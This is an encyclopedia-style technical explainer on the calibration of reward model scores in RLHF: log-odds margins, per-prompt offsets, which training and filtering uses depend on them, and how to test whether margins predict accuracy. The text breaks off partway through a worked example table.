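# Calibration of reward model scores: testing score margins and comparability across prompts

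## What a reward model score means and what training leaves undetermined

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and a language model's response, and returns one number meant to be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement, which they cannot collect for every response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind most chat assistants, they adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. They also use the scores to filter training data and compare language models.

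Calibration of reward model scores concerns what the numbers mean beyond "higher is better". If one response to a prompt scores 3.0 and another scores 1.0, how likely is it that the first is better? If a poem and an answer to a tax question both score 3.0, are they equally good? The usual training method gives a partial answer to the first question but no direct answer to the second, for a reason that can be shown in two lines of algebra.

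### From preference pairs to scores

Most training data for reward models consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of grades. A rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer.

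To get from comparisons to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives every competitor a positive strength, and the probability that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, shows what happens when one writes each strength as e raised to a score r. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ the probability becomes

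P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference inside the brackets is the score margin, m. Solving for it gives m = log(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that y₁ wins. A margin of 0 implies that y₁ has a 50% chance of winning, a margin of 1 implies 73%, a margin of 2 implies 88% (odds of about 7.4 to 1), and a margin of 4 implies 98%.

A pairwise reward model, the conventional kind, is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. Training lowers the loss −log σ(m), averaged over the preference pairs, where m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is 0.13 for a pair ranked correctly with a margin of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a pair ranked wrongly by 2. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward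 differences.

This loss is the reason a margin can be read as log-odds. Suppose 88% of raters prefer the first of two responses. The average loss over all raters is 0.43 with a margin of 1, 0.37 with a margin of 2, and 0.50 with a margin of 4, where the 12% who disagree each add a large loss. The average is lowest at a margin of about 2, where the implied probability matches the 88% of raters who prefer the first response.

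Real training sets rarely contain such a pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response is typically compared with another only once. For a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. Only conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the margins from growing, so one has to measure whether a trained model's margins of 2 are right 88% of the time.

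The 88% figure also depends on assumptions about the raters, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Each response has a fixed true utility, each rater perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 88% is the share of randomly drawn raters who would choose the first response. If the difference in biases followed a standard normal distribution instead, the same margin of 2 would imply about 98%. The percentage also depends on the unit in which the margin is measured. *A-IPO* (2025), a paper on preference training, divides the margin by a constant β in its formula, so a margin of 2 implies only 73% when β is 2.

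### The prompt offset

Lambert notes that adding one constant to every score leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. That freedom is harmless, because a constant shared by all prompts alters no comparison of any kind. But the constant need not be shared. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then, for any two responses to the same prompt,

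r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]

= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so it is the same for r and r′. Zhao states this as a proposition and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models select data, gives the same proof and notes that the shift also preserves every ranking within a prompt. Pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, therefore stays the same.

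The constant c(x) is the prompt offset. A training set with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 offsets undetermined, one for each prompt. Collecting more pairs for each prompt does not help, because extra pairs only make the estimated score differences between responses to the same prompt more precise, and the offset cancels out of every such difference.

An example with four scores shows the problems an offset can cause. Suppose prompts A and B each have one good response and one bad one, the two good responses are equally good, and the two bad ones are equally bad.

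| Prompt | Good response | Bad response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| B | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2 |
| B, after adding 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

With the original scores, the model ranks both pairs correctly, and each pair has a training loss of 0.13. Yet the bad response to A, at 1.0, outscores the good response to B, at −1.0. A filter that keeps everything above zero would keep both responses to A and discard both to B. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula across the two prompts would give the good response to B a 12% chance of being better than the bad response to A.

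Adding 4 to both of B's scores puts both good responses at 3.0 and both bad ones at 1.0, so a cutoff of 2 separates them. This does not change the training loss, and neither would adding 40, which would put the bad response to B far above the good response to A. The preference pairs compare responses only within each prompt, so they give no reason to prefer 4 over 0 or 40. Choosing 4 requires assuming that the two good responses are equally good, a judgement that comes from outside the training data. If even the better response to B was poor, the original scores might have been right.

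The choice of pairs causes this gap, not the Bradley-Terry formula. A label comparing a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B would have c(A) − c(B) in its margin, so it would give information about the difference between the two offsets. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt, and prove that with enough comparisons the estimated reward approaches the true one up to a single additive constant. Absolute ratings also close the gap. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a loss penalising the squared distance between score and rating pulls each prompt's level towards the level of its ratings. Conventional pairwise training uses neither cross-prompt comparisons nor absolute ratings.

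### Why trained levels may still carry information

The proof concerns the loss function and shows that many scoring functions fit the pairs equally well. Training produces one of them, and which one depends on the network, its pre-training and the optimiser. The proof does not show that score levels are random from prompt to prompt.

A reward model uses a single set of network weights to score responses to every prompt. If it were a lookup table with a separate entry for each response, training would leave the offsets undetermined, but such a table would be impossible to fit. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the outputs of two language models. Its more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models are enough to estimate one score for each model. A reward model's training set has about half as many comparisons as responses, so the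 network has to predict scores from features that many prompts and responses share. The offsets come from those same features.

The resulting levels seem to follow a pattern. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that, for two reward models, the expected score of a language model's responses to a prompt can be predicted from the prompt. It offers two possible explanations. First, training sets usually hold many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push the network towards using one scale for all prompts because that helps it generalise. Second, some responses, such as refusals to answer, receive low rewards whatever the prompt. If the network gives refusals roughly the same score on every prompt, other responses can be compared across prompts by how far they score above a refusal.

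Neither explanation is a demonstrated cause, and a prompt's score level can be predictable without being meaningful. For example, a reward model that scored all responses to coding prompts 4 points too low would have perfectly predictable offsets. The paper's application routes each prompt to the language model with the highest expected score. This does not settle whether score levels are meaningful, because it compares language models on the same prompt, so any prompt offset cancels.

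Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took HelpSteer, a set of responses with human ratings of helpfulness, and selected the highest-scoring responses from the whole pool. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt intact, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models in their main test, three of which were pairwise. Removing noise should not have lowered helpfulness, so the averages carried information about quality on that data, even though the pairwise loss has no term that trains for it.

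### Margin calibration and cross-prompt comparability

Margin calibration means that the probability implied by a score margin matches the share of pairs with that margin that the model ranks correctly. For example, the model should rank about 88% of pairs with a margin of 2 correctly. Cross-prompt comparability means that equal scores on different prompts indicate equal quality.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests the two properties separately on a reward model trained to predict an ordered quality grade for a single response. It calls the first "calibration" and the second "cross-sample consistency". Its definition of calibration is looser than the one above because it requires only that accuracy rise with confidence, using the score margin as a proxy for confidence. A model can meet this requirement and still overstate every probability.

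The four scores show how a model's margins can be calibrated even when its scores can't be compared across prompts. If a model scores thousands of prompts like A and B, each with a pair of responses 2 points apart, and orders 88% of the pairs correctly, its margins are calibrated. If a different random number is then added to both scores on each prompt, the margins don't change, but a score of 1.0 may belong to a good response on one prompt and a bad response on another.

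Scores can also be comparable across prompts without having calibrated margins. Suppose a model has both properties and we multiply all its scores by 5. Equal scores stay equal, so the scores remain comparable. But a margin of 2 becomes 10, which implies a probability above 99.99% for pairs that the model still gets right 88% of the time. Dividing by 5 would undo this, but other distortions are harder to reverse. Sun and colleagues observe that any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward preserves the order of all responses, both within and across prompts, but may change the preference probabilities. For instance, taking the exponential of each score turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1.0, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Responses of equal quality still get equal scores, but the same step in quality now produces a margin of 1.7 at the bottom of the scale and 12.7 at the top, so no single divisor can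 correct both.

A good result on one property is therefore no evidence for the other. In particular, benchmarks built from same-prompt pairs, such as the widely used RewardBench, cannot detect a prompt offset of any size.

The term "reward calibration" is also used for other kinds of work. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use it for correcting reward models that favour confident wording. They attached invented confidence ratings to benchmark responses and found that, between two otherwise identical responses, reward models preferred the one with the higher rating. The expected calibration error they report (a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy) applies to the confidence that language models state in their own answers, not to reward model margins. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, correct reward models that score particular language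 models' responses too highly. They fit a constant to add to the scores of one such model, so that its implied win rate matches its record on Chatbot Arena, and retrain the reward model on the corrected preferences. Unlike a prompt offset, this constant changes margins within a prompt, because it depends on which language model wrote the response. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) uses "calibrated" more loosely, for scores that correlate with human ratings of quality. A high correlation over responses to many prompts would be evidence that score levels are comparable across prompts, but it would not establish that a margin of 2 means an 88% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred.

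## Which uses depend on score margins and which on comparable score levels

Few uses of a reward model depend on both score margins and comparable score levels, and some depend on neither. One can test what a use needs by distorting the scores on a single prompt and checking whether the outcome changes. Two distortions are enough. Prompt-specific stretching multiplies every score on prompt x by a positive number a(x), and the prompt offset adds c(x). Together they turn r(x, y) into a(x)·r(x, y) + c(x).

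Stretching the scores, unlike adding an offset, changes the margins and therefore the training loss. But the loss limits stretching only weakly where the training set has few conflicting labels on similar pairs.

| Use of the scores | Offset on one prompt | Stretching on one prompt | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | No effect | No effect | Ranking within prompts |
| Highest and lowest response as a training pair | No effect | No effect | Ranking within prompts |
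| Dropping pairs with small margins | No effect | Changes which pairs remain | Margin calibration |
| Sending pairs with small margins to a stronger judge | No effect | Changes which pairs go | Margin calibration |
| Group-relative training, divided by standard deviation | No effect | No effect | Ranking and relative spacing within prompts |
| Group-relative training without the division | No effect | Changes the prompt's weight | Margin calibration |
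| Training with a learned baseline | Adds noise | Changes the prompt's weight | Margin calibration |
| Average scores of two policies, same prompts | No effect | Changes the prompt's weight | Margin calibration |
| Average scores of two policies, different prompts | Changes the result | Changes the result | Cross-prompt comparability |
| Keeping the top fraction across prompts | Changes the result | Changes the result | Cross-prompt comparability |
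| One acceptance threshold | Changes the result | Changes the result | Cross-prompt comparability |

### Uses that compare responses to the same prompt

In best-of-n selection, a system samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Neither distortion changes the order of the scores, so the system selects the same response. Similarly, the pair stays the same when a developer takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. Both uses ignore the size of the margin, so a pair with scores 0.1 apart enters the DPO training set on the same terms as a pair with scores 5 apart.

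Some developers drop pairs with small margins because they think the labels are more likely to be wrong. An offset shared by all scores on a prompt cancels in the margin, but stretching the scores changes it. Suppose a reward model triples all its margins on coding prompts. A coding pair that should have a margin of 0.5 (a 62% chance that the ranking is right) gets 1.5 (82%) and passes a cutoff of 1, while an equally doubtful pair of poems is dropped. A calibration test that mixes all prompts can miss this if margins are too large on some kinds of prompt and too small on others.

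Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt. It gives each response an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. If the group's scores have mean μ and standard deviation s, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / s.

Now replace every rᵢ with a·rᵢ + c. The mean becomes aμ + c and the standard deviation becomes a·s, so

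Aᵢ′ = (a·rᵢ + c − aμ − c) / (a·s) = a(rᵢ − μ) / (a·s) = Aᵢ.

Subtracting each prompt's mean score removes the offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretching. In the earlier example, the good and bad responses scored 3.0 and 1.0 on prompt A and −1.0 and −3.0 on prompt B. The means are 2 and −2 and both standard deviations are 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1 on both prompts. Adding 4 to B's scores, or tripling them to −3 and −9, doesn't change the advantages.

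The division also removes real differences. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the margin is 0.01 or 10, so a near tie counts as much as a clear win. In larger groups, the relative spacing of the scores still matters, so a nonlinear transformation, such as taking the exponential of each score, changes the advantages. The division also doesn't fully protect against stretching when a developer adds the score to another reward, such as a bonus for passing a software test, because stretching changes how much the score counts relative to the bonus.

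Other methods subtract a baseline without dividing. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use one that compares each response with the average of the others in its group of K. Their formula shows that the advantage is an average of score margins:

Aᵢ = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over the other responses j.

The offset cancels in every term, but the stretching doesn't cancel in any of them. If prompts A and B both give advantages of +2 and −2, tripling B's scores changes its advantages to +6 and −6 and gives it three times as much influence as A on the network's weights. Stretching also changes the effect of the penalty that many training runs impose on a language model for moving away from its starting point. If that penalty has weight β, doubling the scores on one prompt has the same effect on the best trade-off for that prompt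 as halving β.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the score, and subtracts the prediction as a baseline. The offset then cancels only on average. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to 1, so any change in the policy (the language model in training) raises some of them by exactly as much in total as it lowers others. A constant reward for every response therefore contributes nothing to the average update. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the exact gradient unchanged.

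Training works from samples, however, so an offset adds noise. Suppose the two responses to B are equally likely and one parameter controls the choice between them. As it increases, the log-probability of the good response rises at a rate of 0.5 and that of the bad one falls at the same rate. With scores of −1 and −3 and no baseline, sampling the good response contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 to the update and sampling the bad one contributes −3 × −0.5 = 1.5, for an average of 0.5. Adding 40 to both scores changes the contributions to 19.5 and −18.5. The average is still 0.5, but the spread is 19 times as wide. A critic that predicted 38 for this prompt would make both contributions 0.5, although subtracting a prediction cannot undo stretching. The critic could learn to predict offsets if they depend predictably on the prompt, and *Expected Reward Prediction* suggests that they do for two reward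 models.

Comparing two policies by their average scores on the same prompts depends on score margins, because the difference between the averages is the average margin. A constant added to every score on a prompt cancels out, but multiplying a prompt's scores by a larger factor gives that prompt more weight and can reverse the result. For example, a policy that wins by 1 on two prompts and loses by 1 on a third leads by 0.33 on average. If the scores on the third prompt are multiplied by 4, it trails by 0.67. Counting wins instead of averaging scores avoids this problem, since the policy still wins on two of the three prompts.

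### Uses that compare responses to different prompts

Suppose a developer pools the four responses to A and B and keeps the top half for training. With the original scores, the developer keeps both responses to A, including the bad one. Adding 4 to B's scores changes the selection to the two good responses, and adding 40 changes it to both responses to B. Multiplying B's scores can also distort the selection. If they are 3.0 and 1.0, multiplying them by 4 gives 12 and 4, and the bad response to B replaces the good response to A.

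An acceptance threshold, which keeps every response above a fixed score, also depends on the absolute level of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score would leave the top half unchanged but would alter which responses pass the threshold. A threshold also has to mean the same thing when the prompts change. For five of the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of a dataset kept 46% to 60% in another dataset.

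Comparing two policies on different prompts makes the result depend on the offsets between prompts. If one policy gives the bad response to A (1.0) and the other gives the good response to B (−1.0), the worse policy leads by 2 points. If both policies answer both prompts, one badly and the other well, their averages are −1 and 1. The better policy then leads by 2, and adding a constant to B's scores doesn't change that lead.

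Randomly assigning prompts to the two policies removes the bias but leaves noise. If offsets have a standard deviation of 3 points and each policy answers 400 prompts, the difference between the policies' average scores has a standard error of about 0.2 points from the offsets alone. That may be as large as the improvement a developer hopes to detect, so it's better to give both policies the same prompts where possible.

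### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

Deferral means using the reward model's ranking for pairs with large margins and sending pairs with small margins to a person or a more capable model. The offset cancels within each pair, so deferral doesn't need comparable levels. Whether it needs calibrated margins depends on how the developer sets the cutoff. If the developer can send only 10% of pairs, only the order of the margins matters, and doubling them all would not change it. If the developer wants every accepted ranking to have at least a 90% chance of being right, the cutoff should be log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. If all margins are twice as large as they should be, the rankings at that cutoff are right only 75% of the time.

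*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for the same property in AI judges that oversee more capable systems. A judge can seek further guidance at the right moments only if its uncertainty is well calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. According to the paper, a judge needs no extra calibration step if it is trained on the target distribution with a loss such as cross-entropy, of which the Bradley-Terry loss is an example. But seeking guidance matters most for responses unlike the training data, where this guarantee doesn't apply.

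Xu and colleagues do not use small margins to decide when to defer to a stronger judge. A margin can be small because people disagree about the two responses, and then a stronger judge has little to add. It can also be small because the model has seen too few similar examples, which a stronger judge may be able to make up for. Their method tries to measure only this lack of similar examples. It also avoids single-response scores, because scores from several reward models could differ only because the models have different prompt offsets, and that difference would look like uncertainty. Instead, they train a preference model that reads both responses together and returns an estimated margin, g. Its final layer is based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. This layer supplies a second number, u, which is at least 1 and rises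 as the pair becomes less like the training pairs. The method uses g divided by u as the margin, and sends the pair to the judge if u exceeds a threshold.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human-labelled pairs as the preference model and used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the judge. For comparison, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives pairwise accuracy on two benchmarks.

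| Benchmark | Pairs sent to judge | Sent by uncertainty | Sent at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, but selecting by uncertainty still did better than random selection in about the same time. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24.1% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and reached 90.6%, while sending it 42.5%, chosen at random, took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%. However, random selection is an easy baseline to beat, and the experiments do not include deferral on small margins, so they don't show that u is a better signal than the margin.

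Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a language model, treating each of the judge's verdicts as a margin of 2, or 88% confidence. Without the judge, the trained model won 28.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, it won 29.8% when the pairs were selected by uncertainty and 28.5% when they were selected at random. The gain in ranking accuracy is well supported, but the evidence for a gain in the trained model is only suggestive because the confidence intervals for all three win rates, about 2 points either way, overlap.

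### Whether these properties affect the trained model

The operations above show where a distortion could do harm, but how much it harms a trained language model has to be measured. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, an early attempt to connect measurements of reward models with the results of training. The benchmark has 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can mark as correct or incorrect.

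Its 12 metrics fall into two sets. The metrics computed on the human preferences include pairwise accuracy, the correlation between the reward model's ranking of 20 language models and the human ranking, and several measures of confidence in that ranking. Those computed on the marked responses include pairwise accuracy, the results of best-of-n selection, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one.

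To see which metrics mattered, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, each using a different reward model to choose the training pairs. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. In September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and three models without this training. The best trained model was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four of the nine were rated below the original, but by less than the margin of error.

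Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of about 0.77. AUC did best among the correctness metrics. The correlation between a reward model's ranking of language models and the human ranking had almost no predictive value. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the study, suggests using pairwise accuracy to evaluate reward models meant for training and the ranking correlation for those meant to compare language models. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest pairwise accuracy of all the reward models and judges listed, 56.6%, but its ranking of the 20 language models agreed with the human one more closely than any other reward model's. The copy of Llama trained with it was one of the four rated below the original.

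This is weak evidence for any causal claim. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many metrics. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome, but the nine models had been selected partly for high RewardBench scores, which leaves little variation in those scores for measuring a correlation.

The study also could not have detected an effect of either property. Its training pairs depended only on the order of scores within each prompt, which offsets and stretching do not change. Before computing AUC, Frick and colleagues rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes both distortions. They applied the Brier score, usually a measure of calibration, to the ranking of language models rather than to the margins of individual pairs. The study supports testing pairwise accuracy before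 using a reward model to choose DPO pairs, but it provides no evidence on whether such a model also needs calibrated margins or comparable levels.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from software engineering. In *SWE-RM*, they trained reward models that read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a bug and return a probability that the attempt succeeded. These models classify single attempts and are not pairwise reward models. Calibration here concerns score levels, so 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 should have succeeded.

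Two of their models, A and B, were almost equally good at best-of-n selection, raising the agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when the models were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, training with A improved steadily while training with B collapsed. A's AUC, computed over attempts at all tasks together, was 0.095 higher than B's, and its expected calibration error (the average gap between score and success rate over ten bins of scores) was about a third of B's.

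Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that calibration should matter. In their argument, r is an attempt's score, c is its true outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and g is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely. Training on scores moves the weights by the average of r·g, and training on true outcomes would move them by the average of c·g. In a calibrated model, attempts that score r have an average outcome of r, and they conclude that the two updates are equal on average. For a miscalibrated model, they derive a bias equal to the average of (r − E[c | r])·g, where E[c | r] is the success rate among attempts with that score.

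The argument proves less than it appears to, because a reward model's calibration error doesn't determine how well it trains the agent. If an agent solves a task half the time, a reward model that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on that task. But a constant reward contributes nothing to the average update, so the agent learns nothing. A model that scores every success 0.75 and every failure 0.25 has a calibration error of 0.25. With the paper's training method, which subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, it still produces the same advantages as the true outcomes. Error biases the update when it differs between attempts at the same task in a way that group normalisation does not remove, and expected calibration error doesn't isolate that kind of error.

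The SWE-RM experiments leave the same question open. In the main runs, an agent trained on software tests alone solved 51.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, and one trained on the tests plus SWE-RM's score solved 54.8%. On other benchmarks, agents trained on a poorly calibrated reward model's score did much worse than agents trained on SWE-RM's score alone (12.0% against 20.4% on SWE-Bench Live, and 15.0% against 31.3% on Terminal Bench).

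But the poorly calibrated model had also learned from 5,000 attempts instead of about 100,000, and it had a lower AUC. Models A and B differed in the source of their training data, the agents that produced it and the ratio of successes to failures. Poor calibration or poor ranking may have caused the collapse, or both may be symptoms of a model that generalises badly. The results do show that models with equal best-of-n performance can perform differently in reinforcement learning. A separate experiment by Shum and colleagues shows how little best-of-n selection depends on calibration. When they varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data, calibration error on one agent's attempts ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, while the success rate of best-of-32 selection stayed between 69.4% and 71.8%.

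A cleaner experiment would distort one reward model's scores in different ways, without retraining it, and train a policy on each version. One version would apply a strictly increasing curve to all scores, which would change their calibration but preserve every ranking and therefore the pooled AUC. Another would add the same random offset to all of a prompt's scores, with a different offset for each prompt, which would make scores less comparable across prompts but preserve the margins within each prompt. This would separate causes that are confounded in *SWE-RM*. The nearest equivalent for score levels is a preliminary comparison by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who fine-tuned on data selected by raw scores and on data selected after subtracting each prompt's average. They detected no difference between the resulting models.

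## How to test whether score margins predict accuracy

Dropping pairs with small margins, or sending them to a stronger judge, makes sense only if the reward model makes more mistakes on those pairs. One can test this by comparing margins with labels on preference pairs that the model did not train on. Ordinary preference data are enough because prompt offsets cancel in the margins.

Such a test can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that accuracy rises with the margin, so the model ranks a larger share of pairs correctly at a margin of 3 than at a margin of 1. A stronger claim is that the margins are calibrated after rescaling, meaning they match the observed accuracy once the tester divides them by a suitable constant. The strongest is that the raw margins are calibrated, so the model ranks 88% of pairs correctly at a margin of 2. Raw calibration implies calibration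 after rescaling, since the constant can be 1, and both imply that accuracy rises with the margin.

If a developer sends a fixed share of pairs to a judge, accuracy only needs to rise with the margin. If the developer sets a cutoff at a stated probability, it is enough for the margins to be calibrated after rescaling, because a developer who knows the scaling constant can adjust the cutoff. The raw margins need to be calibrated when they go straight into a formula that treats them as log-odds, such as one that combines them with a judge's verdict counted as a margin of 2.

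### Choosing the pairs

The test pairs must be new to the reward model. Bradley-Terry training keeps widening the margin on a pair with a single label, so large margins look more reliable on training pairs than they are on new ones. Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that the second release of the training data for Skywork-Reward, a popular reward model, leaves out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

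The test pairs should also resemble the pairs the model will rank in use. A developer who trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses should test on pairs chosen the same way. Picking extremes favours responses the model scored too high or too low, so the model may rank these pairs correctly less often than random pairs with the same margin. The responses also change as a language model trains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, warns that this shift invalidates a conversion from scores to probabilities fitted at an earlier stage.

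To test calibration after rescaling, the tester should split the data into a fitting half and a test half, keeping all pairs from the same prompt in the same half. Four responses to one prompt give six pairs. If responses 1 and 2 are paired in the fitting half and responses 1 and 3 in the test half, a mistaken score for response 1 affects both halves, so the test half is no longer an independent check.

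### Deciding what the label means

Calibration compares stated probabilities with labels, so its meaning depends on where the labels come from.

| Label | A margin of 2 is calibrated if, among such pairs, |
|---|---|
| One rater's vote | 88% of the votes go to the higher-scored response |
| Majority of several raters | the majority prefers the higher-scored response in 88% of pairs |
| Vote share | the higher-scored response gets 88% of the votes on average |
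| Verified answer | the higher-scored response is the correct one in 88% of pairs |

Whether margins look calibrated can depend on whether the labels come from one rater or a majority vote. Suppose that for every pair with a margin of 2, 88% of all raters would prefer the higher-scored response. One random rater agrees with the model 88% of the time, so the margins are calibrated. But the majority of three independent raters agrees with it 96% of the time, and the majority of five 99% of the time, so the same margins look underconfident when compared with majority labels.

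The opposite can happen when developers train on majority votes. A reward model that has learned the majority labels perfectly will look overconfident when a tester compares it with individual votes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of disagreement among annotators, describes training on majority votes as standard practice.

Vote shares keep the information about disagreement that a majority vote discards. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on calibrating AI judges, shows that the vote share among m randomly chosen raters is an unbiased estimate of the share p in the whole population, with variance p(1 − p)/m. If p is 0.7 and m is 5, the standard error is 0.20 for one pair and 0.014 for the average over 200 such pairs. A tester should therefore group pairs with similar margins and compare each group's average vote share with the model's average predicted probability, because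 a pair-by-pair comparison would count the raters' sampling noise as the model's error.

With several votes per pair, a tester can also check whether margins shrink where raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* compares reward models' implied probabilities on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, pairs that most annotators called a tie, and pairs on which annotators diverged. A tester who drops ties should report it, because dropping them raises accuracy. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, no model can score above 50% on those pairs.

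Testing score margins against verified answers, such as solutions to maths problems, shows whether the margins predict correctness rather than agreement with people. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the condition under which a vote share can be read as a probability of being correct. For example, when 60% of annotators choose the winning answer, that answer must be correct 60% of the time. This condition would fail if annotators shared a misconception. Bradley-Terry training on human preferences fits a model to the votes, so even a model that has learned them perfectly can still fail a test against verified answers.

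### Computing the margins

The tester should score both responses in the prompt format the model will receive in use. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models compare morally acceptable actions with unacceptable ones. INF-ORM-70B ranked 39.4% of the pairs correctly when the prompt asked whether "the following action" was acceptable, and 99.6% when the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action.

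Storing scores at full precision is also important because rounding can create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two different scores near 20 can round to the same value. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts equal scores as errors. Counting them as half correct is fairer when rounding causes the tie. Rounding is an even bigger problem for probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among fixed options, describes a model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals. In about three quarters of its answers, it gives one option exactly 1.00, which no rescaling can correct.

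The order of subtraction matters too. If the margin is the preferred score minus the rejected score, as in the training loss, the label for "is the first response better?" is 1 for every pair, so the observed frequency is 100% at every stated probability. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stored its pairs in a fixed order, with a label of 1 throughout, and gives this as the reason its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

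The tester can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to treat σ(|m|), where |m| is the absolute margin, as the model's confidence and record whether the higher-scored response is the preferred one. The second, used in *RewardUQ*, is to enter each pair in both orders, once with margin m and once with margin −m and the opposite label. Swapping the responses turns a probability of p into 1 − p, so the results below 0.5 mirror those above it.

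Both methods give the same calibration error if no bin straddles 0.5. If each pair is counted in both orders and the number of equal-width bins is odd, the middle bin contains every near tie in both orders. Its average probability and observed frequency are then both exactly 0.5, which hides any calibration error among the near ties.

### Plotting accuracy against the margin

Consider a test with 1,000 pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the pairs in a bin have the same absolute margin.

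| Pairs | Absolute margin | Stated confidence | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 162 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 186 | 0.62 |
| 250 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 185 | 0.74 |
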